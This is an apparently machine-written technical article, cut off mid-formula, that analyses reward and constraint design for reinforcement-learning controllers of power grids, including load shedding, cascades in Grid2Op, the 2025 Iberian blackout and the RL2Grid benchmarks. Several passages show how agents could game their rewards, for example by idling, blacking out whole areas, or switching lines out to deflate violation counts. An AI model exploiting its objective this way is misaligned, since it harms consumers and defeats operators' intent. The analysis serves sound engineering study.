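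They then added a bonus for every transformer left alone, and the number of adjustments fell as they raised its weight. The bonus applies even while voltages are outside the band, so its weight has an upper limit. If the penalty for a violation were 50 points and the bonus were 4 points per untouched transformer, an agent that did nothing would score 18 points a step while the violation continued.

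Their agents also performed well despite errors in the grid model. On a 200-bus grid, agents trained with line data wrong by up to 20% still fixed nearly every voltage problem in one action, although they controlled losses somewhat less well. On a simplified model of the New England grid, an agent fixed 5,000 cases involving ten outages absent from its training, each in one action. All of these tests were simulations, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

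Newer designs are meant to keep savings from outweighing violations. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Curative Curtailment with Partial Measurement Availability* (2024) adds a fixed jump to the reward, so that any action that clears every violation earns more than any action that leaves one. Cost then matters only when choosing between actions that respect the limits, much as in the European guideline. The jump makes the reward discontinuous, which usually makes learning harder. The simulator also computes the reward from voltages and line loadings that the agent cannot observe. This helps in training because distribution grids have few sensors, and controllers often have to rely on whatever measurements are available, such as the household meter readings in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025).

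*PowerZooJax*, a benchmark published in September 2026, counts voltage violations as a separate cost instead of including them in the reward. In its distribution-grid task, six controllers curtail consumers' demand or shift it to other times, in half-hour steps, and the reward is the negative of the network's losses. *PowerZooJax* notes that reducing losses conflicts with avoiding voltage violations, since lower losses often push voltages towards the edges of the band. It compares two standard learning methods with two that take account of the separate cost, and with simple rules such as reducing demand every day between 16:00 and 21:00.

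Separating the numbers for voltage and losses removes the need to weight one against the other, but neither includes a penalty for the inconvenience to consumers when the agent curtails their demand. Lower demand usually means less current and smaller losses, so the agent can raise its reward by making consumers use less.

### Shedding load after a fault

A short circuit pulls down the voltage around it until protective equipment clears the fault, usually within a tenth of a second. Voltage should then recover almost at once, but on a hot day it may not, because the dip can stall the motors of thousands of home air conditioners. Stalled motors draw very large currents, which hold the voltage down for several seconds until the motors' own protection disconnects them. Engineers call this fault-induced delayed voltage recovery. Disconnecting some load helps the voltage recover sooner.

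Automatic relays at substations already shed load when the local voltage stays below a set threshold. They do not coordinate with one another, so they may shed more than necessary. Operators work from tables of actions that engineers prepared for a few expected situations. The 2011 blackout in the south-western United States unfolded in 11 minutes, too fast for operators to understand the causes and respond effectively (Huang, Huang et al., 2019, *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

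Their agent controls three substations on a simulated 39-bus grid. Every tenth of a second, it reads the voltages and the load still connected, and chooses at each substation whether to shed a fifth of the original load. Its reward is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1000 & \text{if any voltage is below 0.95 more than 4 s after the fault clears}\\ -260\,D_t-150\,P_t-3\,u_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

- $D_t$ is the voltage shortfall, added up over the monitored buses. The agent loses points for voltage below 0.7 in the first 0.33 seconds after the fault clears, below 0.8 until 0.5 seconds, below 0.9 until 1.5 seconds, and below 0.95 after that. These steps follow a US utility's recovery standard.
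- $P_t$ is the load shed at that step, in per unit.
- $u_t$ penalises an invalid action, namely an order to shed load at a substation that has none left.

The agent gets no reward for raising voltage above the required level, so it has no reason to shed more load once the voltage has recovered. But shedding load raises voltage, and the reward sets no upper limit, so the agent would not be penalized for raising the voltage too far. Overvoltage was central to the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

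Huang and colleagues describe tuning the reward weights as a challenge. They estimated a rough range for each weight by simulating random actions, trained agents with several combinations from those ranges, and kept the one that performed best.

### When one weight decides

Suppose the fault cleared 1.5 seconds ago and the voltage at one bus is 0.93, a shortfall of 0.02. Without load shedding, the bus will recover in another second, or ten steps, well before the four-second deadline. If the agent sheds a fifth of the load at one substation, 26 megawatts, the bus will recover in two steps. The values in the table are undiscounted and based on one per unit of load being 100 megawatts.

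| Points lost | Wait | Shed 26 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage shortfall | 52.0 | 10.4 |
| Load shed, at a weight of 150 | 0 | 39.0 |
| Total | 52.0 | 49.4 |
| Total with a load weight of 200 | 52.0 | 62.4 |

With the weight that Huang and colleagues published, the agent cuts off consumers to avoid 0.8 seconds of slightly low voltage, but with a weight of 200 it waits. The decision changes at a weight of 160, only 7% above the published one, and no rule or electricity price determines whether the weight should be above or below 160.

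The deadline penalty outweighs everything else in the reward. In one of the heavy-load tests, the three substations together served about 400 megawatts. Disconnecting all of it would incur a penalty of about 600 points, while a single bus at 0.949 per unit just after the deadline incurs 1,000. The agent would therefore score higher by blacking out all three areas than by missing the voltage standard by 0.001 per unit.

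In testing, the agent earned more reward than the relays in 92% of the 462 scenarios that required load shedding. The researchers also compared it with an optimiser that computes the best action from a model of the grid. The agent earned more than the optimiser in 57% of cases when the optimiser's model was accurate, and in 91% when two of the model's air-conditioner settings were off by 10%. The agent needed 0.13 seconds of computing time per event, while the optimiser needed almost 24.

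Those comparisons measured performance by the agent's own reward, so they could not show whether the reward was sound. More direct evidence comes from a single scenario, in which the agent shed about 135 megawatts less load than the relays and the voltage recovered faster. PNNL (2019), the US national laboratory where most of the team worked, announced that the method could reduce the number of affected customers by 20 to 65% in a test environment. The reward counts megawatts rather than customers, and the number of customers affected depends on who is connected where load is shed.

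In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) built the recovery standard into the reward so that there were no weights to tune. They report that their agent acted faster and more effectively than a conventional relay. A reward that counts both voltage and lost load still implies how much of one is worth giving up for the other, unless it always puts one first.

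### Who loses power

The whole region benefits when voltage recovers, but only consumers at the agent's three substations lose power to make that happen. Huang and colleagues' reward penalizes the total megawatts shed, regardless of location. Cutting 60 megawatts from one town brings the same penalty as cutting 20 from each of three, so the agent may disconnect the same neighbourhood after every fault if that works best electrically. The reward also penalizes shedding only at the moment of disconnection, and the simulated event lasts eight seconds, so a five-minute outage receives the same penalty as a five-hour one.

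Nor does the reward distinguish a hospital from any other load. A designer could multiply each substation's load by a priority, $w_j$:

$$P_t=\sum_j w_j\,\Delta P_{j,t}.$$

Here $\Delta P_{j,t}$ is the load shed at substation $j$. If the substation in the example served a hospital and had a priority of 10, shedding 26 megawatts there would incur a 390-point penalty. The agent would wait, but it would still disconnect the hospital to avoid the 1,000-point penalty for missing the deadline. The designer would have to remove that action from the agent's options to prevent this.

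Priorities are also too coarse at this level, because a substation serving 130 megawatts supplies a hospital along with tens of thousands of homes. Recent research has moved to distribution grids, which have switches closer to individual consumers. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) combines load shedding with switching, so an agent can reroute power to some consumers instead of cutting them off. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) uses local generators and renewable sources to restore supply after a blackout. It gives priority to hospitals, emergency services and other essential infrastructure, which Huang and colleagues' agent could not distinguish from other consumers when deciding whom to disconnect.

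## Cascading failures and the Iberian blackout of April 2025

Load shedding is a last resort for stopping a disturbance from spreading across a grid. An agent can learn to prevent that spread only if its simulator reproduces it. In the simulator Grid2Op, cascading failures spread only through overloaded lines, but the cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through high voltage.

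### How a cascade runs in Grid2Op

Grid2Op's *Parameters* documentation page gives two rules for automatic disconnection. A line trips at once if its flow exceeds a hard threshold, for example twice its thermal limit. By default, a line with a smaller overload trips on its third consecutive step over the limit. It then stays out of service for ten steps.

Suppose three lines of equal resistance bring 300 megawatts to a town. Lines A and B can each carry up to 140 megawatts, and line C can carry up to 160. Lightning disconnects line A at 18:00.

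| Step | What happens | Loading of B | Loading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | A is lost | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 18:05 | B is overloaded for a second step | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 18:10 | B trips and the simulator recalculates the flows | Off | 1.88 |
| 18:15 | C is overloaded for a second step | Off | 1.88 |
| 18:20 | C trips, the town loses power and the episode ends | Off | Off |

The agent has four chances to act between the lightning strike and the blackout. If B's trip had pushed C above the hard threshold, C would have tripped within the 18:10 step, and the agent would have had only two chances.

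This pace is realistic for many line failures. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of outages in historical cascades typically follow one another at intervals of 10 to 20 minutes. However, an older release of Grid2Op can run long cascades faster than its settings imply, because it adds one to a line's overload count at every recalculation instead of once per step. A newly overloaded line can therefore use up its whole allowance while no simulated time passes.

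The Grid2Op simulator penalizes a cascade mainly by ending the episode. Without this rule, according to a Grid2Op tutorial (2020), an agent rewarded for spare line capacity would do best by disconnecting every line.

### What the simulation leaves out

On a real grid, protective relays also disconnect generators when voltage or frequency leaves a set range, and they separate areas whose generators no longer turn in step. Grid2Op is not designed to simulate fast automatic controls, although a user can connect power-flow software that includes some of them. Its developers list protection against voltage violations as a possible addition.

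Because losing any load ends the episode, agents also never encounter a partial blackout. A real grid can keep running after a district loses power, or it can collapse ten minutes later. Since version 1.11.0, Grid2Op has had an option to let an episode continue after the agent itself disconnects a load or generator, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*. The option is off by default.

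### Why an average hides rare blackouts

A complete simulation of cascades would not be enough, because an agent that maximises expected reward still weights each loss by how often it occurs.

In this invented example, a cautious policy spends €100,000 a week on preventive redispatch and never has a blackout. A lean policy spends nothing on preventive redispatch but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of a blackout that costs €50 million.

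| | Cautious policy | Lean policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an ordinary week | €100,000 | €0 |
| Chance of a blackout in a week | 0 | 0.1% |
| Expected weekly cost | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of weeks | €100,000 | €5 million |

An agent that minimises expected cost chooses the lean policy, which has a 65% chance of at least one blackout in 20 years. This choice is reasonable if €50 million covers all the harm from a blackout. But if the harm exceeds €100 million, the cautious policy is cheaper, and few designers could estimate the cost of a large blackout to within a factor of two.

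An agent may also never experience a blackout during training. If it practises the lean policy for 500 simulated weeks, the chance of this is 61%. Without a blackout, the penalty in the reward has no effect on what the agent learns, however large it is.

The last row of the table uses a risk measure called conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen share $q$ of the worst outcomes:

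$$\text{CVaR}_q=\frac{1}{q}\int_0^q C(u)\,du.$$

Here $C(u)$ is the cost exceeded in a share $u$ of weeks. With $q$ at 1%, a tenth of the worst weeks under the lean policy contain a blackout, so their average cost is €5 million. An agent that minimised this measure would choose the cautious policy by a wide margin.

The choice of $q$ matters too. A policy that causes blackouts in 2% of weeks and one that causes them in 5% both average €50 million over their worst 1% of weeks, so the measure rates them equally. It also does not solve the training problem, because the worst 1% of 500 weeks is five weeks, which may not include a blackout.

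A risk measure also cannot distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones unless the reward does. The mathematical description of Grid2Op puts every reward between 0 and 1 and suggests a reward of zero for every step after a failure. Over a week of 2,016 steps, a blackout can therefore reduce the total reward by at most 2,016 points. Without discounting, an agent maximising expected reward would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of that loss for a gain of about 0.001 points per step. If it maximised the average of its worst 1% of weeks instead, it would need a gain of about 0.1 points per step. Under either objective, the agent would have no more incentive to prevent a national blackout than to prevent the loss of one town at the same step.

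### Training an agent to interrupt a cascade

Zhou and colleagues extended the influence graph, a model that records how the failure of one component makes others more likely to fail. Earlier versions linked each round of outages only to the round before. Their version accounts for all previous outages and current line loadings, and adds an agent that can disconnect one line in each round or do nothing. A deliberate disconnection can stop a cascade by diverting power away from lines that are about to fail.

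They built the simulation on Grid2Op but changed how failures spread. A line with loading $\rho$ between 1.0 and 1.5 trips with probability $2(\rho-1)$, so a loading of 1.2 gives a 40% chance, and a line at 1.5 or above always trips. If the grid splits, the simulator balances each part separately and sheds load where generation is too low, which allows partial blackouts. The reward for each round is

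$$R_t=-c_t-100f_t-\alpha a_t-100\left(1-e^{-0.01N_t}\right)-\frac{L_{t-1}-L_t}{L_{t-1}}.$$

- $c_t$ is 1 if the cascade continues.
- $f_t$ is 1 if the power-flow calculation fails.
- $a_t$ is 1 if the agent tries to disconnect a line, and $\alpha$ is a penalty of less than one point.
- $N_t$ is the number of lines newly lost.
- $L_t$ is the load still connected.

Losing one line subtracts 0.995 points from the agent's score, and losing all the remaining load subtracts 1. Suppose one round of failures takes out two lines but no load, and another takes out one line and 90% of the load. If the cascade then stops, the first outcome scores −2.98 and the second −2.90, so an agent maximizing its score would choose the second. The penalty of 100 prevents this only if the power-flow calculation also fails.

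In tests on 1,000 random cascades on a 118-bus grid, the trained agent clearly reduced the number of rounds and line outages but only slightly reduced load shedding. Zhou and colleagues explain that load shedding contributes less to the reward than the other terms.

Every training episode on this grid began after two to four lines had failed, often lines that meet at the same point, because historical outages cluster in this way. This gives the agent plenty of practice with rare events, but does not teach it to run the grid beforehand so that the same outages would do less damage.

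### Ranking actions by predicted failure

Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, used predictions instead of a reward. They took 2,860 states of a 14-substation Grid2Op grid after one or two lines had failed, and replayed each state with eight possible first actions, keeping everything else unchanged. The actions were to do nothing, redispatch power plants or reconnect a line. They then trained a neural network on these replays to predict the five steps after each action.

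The controller ranks actions by their predicted results, putting those that avoid ending the episode first, then those that avoid a cascade, and then those with the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line. It carries out the top-ranked action, observes the result and plans again. Because the order of these criteria is fixed, a lower loading can never compensate for a predicted blackout, whereas it could in a weighted reward.

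Liu and Tian tested the controller on 90 new episodes. They also tested another controller that ran the simulator for every option instead of relying on predictions.

| | Do nothing | Prediction | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes ending in failure | 53.3% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Episodes with a cascade | 51.1% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Automatic line trips per episode | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Average worst line loading | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
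| Actions per episode | 0 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The predictive controller failed in only one more episode than the full simulation and took about half as many actions. Five of the 90 episodes ended during the initial outage, before any controller could act. None of the 42 episodes that survived without intervention failed under the predictive controller.

Failures fell by more than three quarters, while the average worst loading fell by only 3%. A reward based on that loading would have risen little despite this improvement. In one episode, a line's loading was 1.80, and seven of the eight options led to a cascade. Reconnecting another line brought the worst loading down to 0.87. The network had greatly overestimated the loading after that action, at 1.73, but still ranked the action first.

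The fixed order does not fully solve the problem of rare losses, because the controller converts each predicted probability of failure into a yes or no and so treats any risk below the threshold as zero. The ranking also leaves out the cost of redispatch. Liu and Tian caution that they tested only one small simulated grid and looked only five steps ahead.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

Both studies deal with cascades that spread when lines overload. Bialek notes in *Iberian blackout* (2026) that most large blackouts have been of this kind, including those in Italy in 2003 and across Europe in 2006. The Iberian blackout was the first in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another as voltage rose, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. ENTSO-E set up the 49-member expert panel that investigated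 the blackout.

The blackout cut off all load in both countries, 25,638 megawatts in mainland Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that it affected 55 million people. Full restoration took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The table combines the timeline in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

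| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, mainly within Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation develops between Iberia and the rest of Europe |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts; smaller ones lose 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, losing 727 megawatts |
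| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, losing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the blackout is complete |

Voltage rose partly because the lines carried little power. A transmission line produces reactive power, which raises voltage, but it also absorbs reactive power in an amount that grows with the square of its current. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more than it absorbs. EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, describes the 400,000-volt grid in areas with a lot of solar power as very lightly loaded.

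Spain's transmission system operator, Red Eléctrica, responded to the oscillations by reconnecting ten lines and lowering the output of some southern plants to reduce exports to France. These steps reduced line loadings further. It also disconnected some reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage had dropped during the oscillations. Together, the measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which was still within its permitted range at 12:32.

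Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant reduced its output or tripped, it absorbed less reactive power and the lines carried less current, so voltage rose and more plants tripped. The defence plans were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, and automatic load shedding then made the overvoltage worse by reducing the current in the lines even further. Bialek notes, however, that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

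### When each reward would have changed

No learning agent was involved in the blackout. Applying the published rewards to these events shows whether the rewards measure the relevant quantities, but not what an agent trained on them would have done.

Grid2Op would probably have missed the cascade. Given that day's planned generation and consumption, there would have been no overloaded line for its standard rules to trip at the start, and those rules cannot disconnect a generator for high voltage. The simulated grid would have continued to the next step, and better reward weights would not have changed that.

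The table instead assumes that the designer had accurate measurements from the real grid.

| Quantity in the reward | First sign of danger |
|---|---|
| Survival | At the 12:35 step, after the blackout |
| Line loading or energy losses | None before the collapse; the reward would probably have risen |
| Operating cost | None; lowering the southern plants' output would have counted as a cost |
| Damping of oscillations | Around 12:19, but gone by about 12:22 |
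| Distance of voltage from its nominal value | Gradually, as voltage rose before the trips |
| Voltage outside 0.95 to 1.05 per unit | Between 12:32:00 and 12:33:16 |
| Voltage above Spain's limit of 435,000 volts | About 12:33:18 |
| Low voltage after a fault | Only during the collapse |

Rewards for spare line capacity would have increased as Red Eléctrica reduced the flows. The 2022 competition winner's reward, which shrinks with each disconnected line, would have risen about 148-fold when the ten lines were reconnected, if nothing else had changed. An N-1 reward based on line loadings would probably have risen too, because the reconnected lines gave power more paths to flow through.

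The reward by Papadopoulos and colleagues that includes damping would have registered the second oscillation, 13 minutes before the trips. But it has no term for the voltage itself, so it would have indicated that the danger was over once the oscillation stopped.

Voltage rewards measure the right quantity, but many would have changed too late. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) gives 417,900 volts on the transmission side of the Granada transformer when it tripped. That is 1.045 per unit, inside the usual band. If every other bus had also been inside the band, Grid Mind's reward would have been at its maximum of 100. The last readings before the Badajoz trips were between 429,900 and 434,000 volts, outside the band but within the Spanish limit. Some plants' protection was set to trip at voltages below the limits in the rules, so even a reward that copied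 those limits exactly would have given almost no warning.

A penalty based on how long a violation lasts could have missed the event. Spain's voltage exceeded 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds, but the official European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) includes the relevant passage of the panel's final report.

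Most of these signals would have come too late for an agent that acts every five minutes. The final rise in voltage and the cascade took 84 seconds, between the 12:30 and 12:35 steps. Huang and colleagues' load-shedding agent, which acts every tenth of a second, could have made about 840 decisions in that time. But its reward penalises only low voltage, and its only action, disconnecting load, would have pushed the voltage higher.

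The amount of reactive power that the grid could still absorb within seconds would have been a more useful quantity. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves could have prevented the cascade. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. Only ten conventional plants were providing voltage control, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. A reward that counted fast reserves in each area would probably have been low well before the first oscillation, while there was still time to start another plant.

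None of the congestion, voltage-control or load-shedding rewards described so far includes such reserves. Spain's rules for power plants had a similar gap. Several large conventional plants met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time and faced no economic penalty for it.

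## RL2Grid: security limits written as constraints

Most of the rewards described so far combine security with other aims in one number, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty for breaking a limit. A designer can instead count violations separately and cap them, as *PowerZooJax* does for voltage in distribution grids. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to transmission grids in *RL2Grid*. The team included staff of RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO, the British system operator.

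RL2Grid is a benchmark built on the Grid2Op simulator. Entrants in RTE's competitions chose their own inputs, actions and rewards, so it was hard to tell whether a better result came from a better learning method. RL2Grid standardizes these choices for 39 tasks on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. In 32 tasks the agent changes the topology, and in the other seven it controls power plants and any batteries. An episode lasts four weeks, or about 8,000 five-minute steps, compared with one week in most earlier work.

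The choice of actions already favours survival. One substation on the larger grids can have more than 65,000 configurations, so RL2Grid includes easier tasks with fewer actions. The researchers simulated randomly chosen actions for 72 hours, ranked them by how long the grid kept running, and kept the top 50 for the easiest level. This ranking may have removed configurations that cut losses or improve N-1 security without prolonging survival.

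### The reward and its weights

For topology tasks, the reward at each step is

$$R=0.1\,R_{\text{survive}}+0.3\,R_{\text{overload}}+0.3\,R_{\text{cost}}.$$

- $R_{\text{survive}}$ is a constant for staying up, scaled by the length of the episode to lie between 0 and 1.
- $R_{\text{overload}}$ measures spare line capacity on a scale from −1 to 1. Overloads lower it, and in tasks without constraints so does a fixed penalty for disconnected lines.
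- $R_{\text{cost}}$ lies between −1 and 0 and covers redispatch and energy losses. Its weight rises to 0.6 when the agent controls power plants.

The researchers tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each weight and kept the values that performed best. Survival, their main measure of success, got the smallest weight. An agent that keeps the grid running also keeps earning points for spare capacity, so the small weight matters less than it seems to.

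It could matter more when the agent controls power plants. Suppose $R_{\text{overload}}$ is 0.4 and $R_{\text{cost}}$ is −0.25. With weights of 0.3 and 0.6, they add up to −0.03 per step. If the survival part is at its maximum of 1 at every step, the total is 0.07. But the description could also mean that the survival part adds up to 1 over the whole episode. It would then contribute about 0.00001 per step, so the total would stay negative and the agent would gain by letting the grid fail early.

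The best discount factor in the researchers' search was 0.9, the lowest they tried. At 0.9, a reward keeps 28% of its value if it is one hour away and 8% if it is two hours away. An agent trained this way has almost no incentive in the early afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, whatever the reward contains.

### Idle and recovery rules

RL2Grid also offers two handwritten rules based on competition entries and operators' practice. Under the idle rule, the agent does nothing while every line's loading is below 0.95. The recovery rule instead uses these periods to restore the original topology, one substation per step, starting with the substation that has changed most. Under both rules, the learned policy takes over when any line's loading exceeds 0.95.

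The handwritten rules therefore determine which situations the agent can respond to. Three equal parallel lines at a loading of 0.7 may break the N-1 rule, but neither handwritten rule would activate the learned policy. The agent has no choice to make at that point, so no reward or constraint could teach it to act.

### Putting a price on violations

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and adds one or more separate totals, called costs. These costs count violations, not money. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is its expected total for cost $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that cost, the problem is

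$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le\tau_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The designer chooses a threshold, such as 50 overloads per episode, instead of a weight. An engineer can more easily judge whether 50 overloads is too many than whether a megawatt of lost load should subtract 150 points or 160.

Most learning methods cannot handle the constraints directly, so researchers commonly use the Lagrangian method, which turns them back into penalties:

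$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\left(J_{C_i}(\pi)-\tau_i\right).$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a price on one cost, and it changes during training. The program first adjusts the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$ at the current prices. It then adjusts each price, which in the basic version of the method means

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda_i+k\left(J_{C_i}-\tau_i\right)\right),$$

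where $k$ sets the speed of the change.

Suppose the threshold is 50, $k$ is 0.05 and the penalty per overload starts at zero. If the agent averages 70 overloads per episode, the penalty rises to 1 point. If the average then falls to 60, the penalty still rises, to 1.5. If the average falls again to 40, the penalty drops back to 1. Training ideally settles where the average is just within the threshold. The agent has no lasting incentive to reduce overloads further, and it will cause as many as the threshold allows if they help it earn reward.

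The threshold also applies to an average over episodes. Nine episodes without an overload and one with 500 average exactly 50, so a policy can meet a threshold of 50 and still have a disastrous episode. A threshold of zero prevents this, but the basic update can then never lower the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier). A count cannot be negative, so the weight rises after every batch of episodes that contains a violation and otherwise stays the same.

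### Load loss and overloads

RL2Grid has two sets of constraints and applies each to all 32 topology tasks, which makes 64 constrained tasks with one set each.

The load-loss set adds 1 to the cost when generation falls short of demand and 1 when part of the grid becomes an island. Its threshold is zero. Marchesini and colleagues note that on a real grid this limit applies at every instant, but they wrote it as a total over the episode because popular methods for safe reinforcement learning work with totals. Either event ends the episode, so the cost is at most 2 regardless of when the failure occurs. The constraint penalises the same event that ends the survival reward and provides no earlier signal.

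The other set counts overloads. Its cost at step $t$ is

$$C_t=\sum_{\ell}\left(O_{\ell,t}+D_{\ell,t}\right).$$

$O_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if line $\ell$ is overloaded, and $D_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if the line is out of service because the simulator tripped it after an overload. The total over the episode must stay below a threshold. The benchmark's appendix lists thresholds of 0 for overloads and 50 for load loss, but the two labels are almost certainly swapped. The main text requires zero for load loss, and a 2026 follow-up with some of the same authors gives 0 for load loss and 50 for overloads.

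The table shows the result of applying a threshold of 50 to four invented months. It compares this with the results under a strict limit at every step and under a short-term rating that allows a loading of up to 1.10 for 20 minutes.

| Overloads in the month | Count | Threshold of 50 | Strict limit | Short-term rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line at 1.05 for ten minutes on each of 24 days | 48 | Met | Broken | Met |
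| One line at 1.60 for ten minutes on each of 24 days | 48 | Met | Broken | Broken |
| 24 lines at 1.30 together for ten minutes, once | 48 | Met | Broken | Broken |
| One line at 1.05 for ten minutes on each of 26 days | 52 | Broken | Broken | Met |

European and North American rules are closest to the last column. The count doesn't reflect how large an overload is or how many lines are overloaded at once. A limit on the count therefore allows the third month, when the grid may have been minutes from a cascading failure, but forbids the fourth, which the equipment could tolerate.

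The allowance also permits some line trips. A line that stays overloaded adds 2 to the count before it trips on the third step, then 1 for each step it is out of service. If it returns after Grid2Op's default of ten steps, it adds 12 in total, so four such trips in a month add 48.

An agent could also lower the count by switching out an overloaded line before the simulator trips it, because $D_{\ell,t}$ covers only lines that the simulator disconnected. The line's power would move to neighbouring lines and might overload them. If those lines had enough spare capacity, though, the count would stop at 1 or 2 instead of reaching 12. The reward's fixed penalty for disconnected lines would not discourage this, since RL2Grid drops that penalty in constrained tasks.

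A blackout also stops the count of overloads. An agent under the overload constraint has no load-loss constraint, so its only reason to keep the grid running is the reward it would lose. If the penalty for overloads rises high enough, a short episode with few overloads can score higher than a long one.

Discounting would loosen the threshold further. RL2Grid defines the overload constraint as a sum of undiscounted costs, but its general formula for the Lagrangian method discounts costs as it does rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, a line overloaded at every step adds only 10 to the discounted total, so a threshold of 50 would allow five lines to be overloaded all the time.

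### Results on the three sizes of grid

The researchers tested several standard learning methods. The most successful was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The table gives the share of an episode that agents survived at the easiest level of the topology tasks.

| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule | Best of all methods |
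|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, with an opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with an opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule also helped weaker methods substantially, raising one from 0.07 to 0.86. Marchesini and colleagues note that staying idle worked better there than restoring the original topology. On the larger grids, the recovery rule did better in all nine comparisons. This may be because split substations do more harm when they accumulate on a large grid over several days, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

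Even the best result on the larger grids, 0.29 of an episode, means that the grid failed after about eight days on average. Agents that controlled power plants were tested without the handwritten rules and survived at most 0.25 of an episode on any grid. Short training may explain part of the weakness, because each run had 48 hours of computing time and agents with the rules completed far fewer steps in that time. The results leave out operating cost, so they do not show whether the cost part of the reward had any effect.

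The constrained tests used a Lagrangian version of PPO on the 14-substation grid with 50 actions. The agent controlled the grid poorly and frequently exceeded the thresholds. Its overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without constraints, which had also broken the overload limit. The researchers hypothesise that the constrained problem was so hard to optimise that the agent did not learn to operate the grid well.

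The load-loss results support this explanation. PPO with the idle rule survived 0.99 of an episode without any constraint, so a policy that almost never loses load exists on this grid. The constrained objective favored such a policy, but the agent did not find one, so the failure was in the learning rather than the objective. The penalty weight may have contributed. Early in training nearly every episode ends in a blackout, and with a threshold of zero the weight keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the rest of the reward. The agent then learns little about which of its failed attempts were better.

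For the overload constraint, it is harder to tell whether bad learning or a bad objective is at fault, because no published work reports a policy that runs this grid for a month with fewer than 50 overloads.

### Several agents on one grid

The follow-up, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), divides each grid into zones with one agent per zone. The agents share a reward and, in constrained tasks, a single count of violations, because an action in one zone can overload a line in another. The table gives the share of an episode survived on the 14-substation grid in tests on two years of data. A policy of doing nothing scored 0.18.

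| Training | Three agents | One agent for the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Load-loss constraint | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Overload constraint | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The single agent's 0.38 came from a new task with about 200 actions, compared with 50 for the earlier 0.74. The reward weights and discount factor had also changed, so the lower result is not a failed replication.

Marchesini and colleagues call these agents' compliance with the constraints promising, even though the agents controlled the grid poorly. But the agents survived so briefly that the overload result is hard to interpret. An agent that survives 0.01 of an episode runs the grid for less than seven hours, or about 80 steps. It could overload a line at more than half of those steps and still stay below 50 overloads. Overloads per step survived would be a fairer measure.

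The three agents with the load-loss constraint mostly settled on a single topology change that increased spare line capacity. They then survived about as long as a controller that did nothing. If the constraint made the agents cautious, it did so mainly by discouraging them from acting, which does not help on a grid that needs intervention.

The idle rule also stopped helping once several agents had to coordinate, and cut their survival during training from about 84% to 20%. According to the researchers, agents that act only in emergencies get too little practice at changes that take several coordinated steps.

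The new benchmark has reward problems of its own. For each line, the printed formula for $R_{\text{overload}}$ is

$$\max\left(0,\frac{\text{flow}-\text{limit}}{\text{limit}}\right)-d,$$

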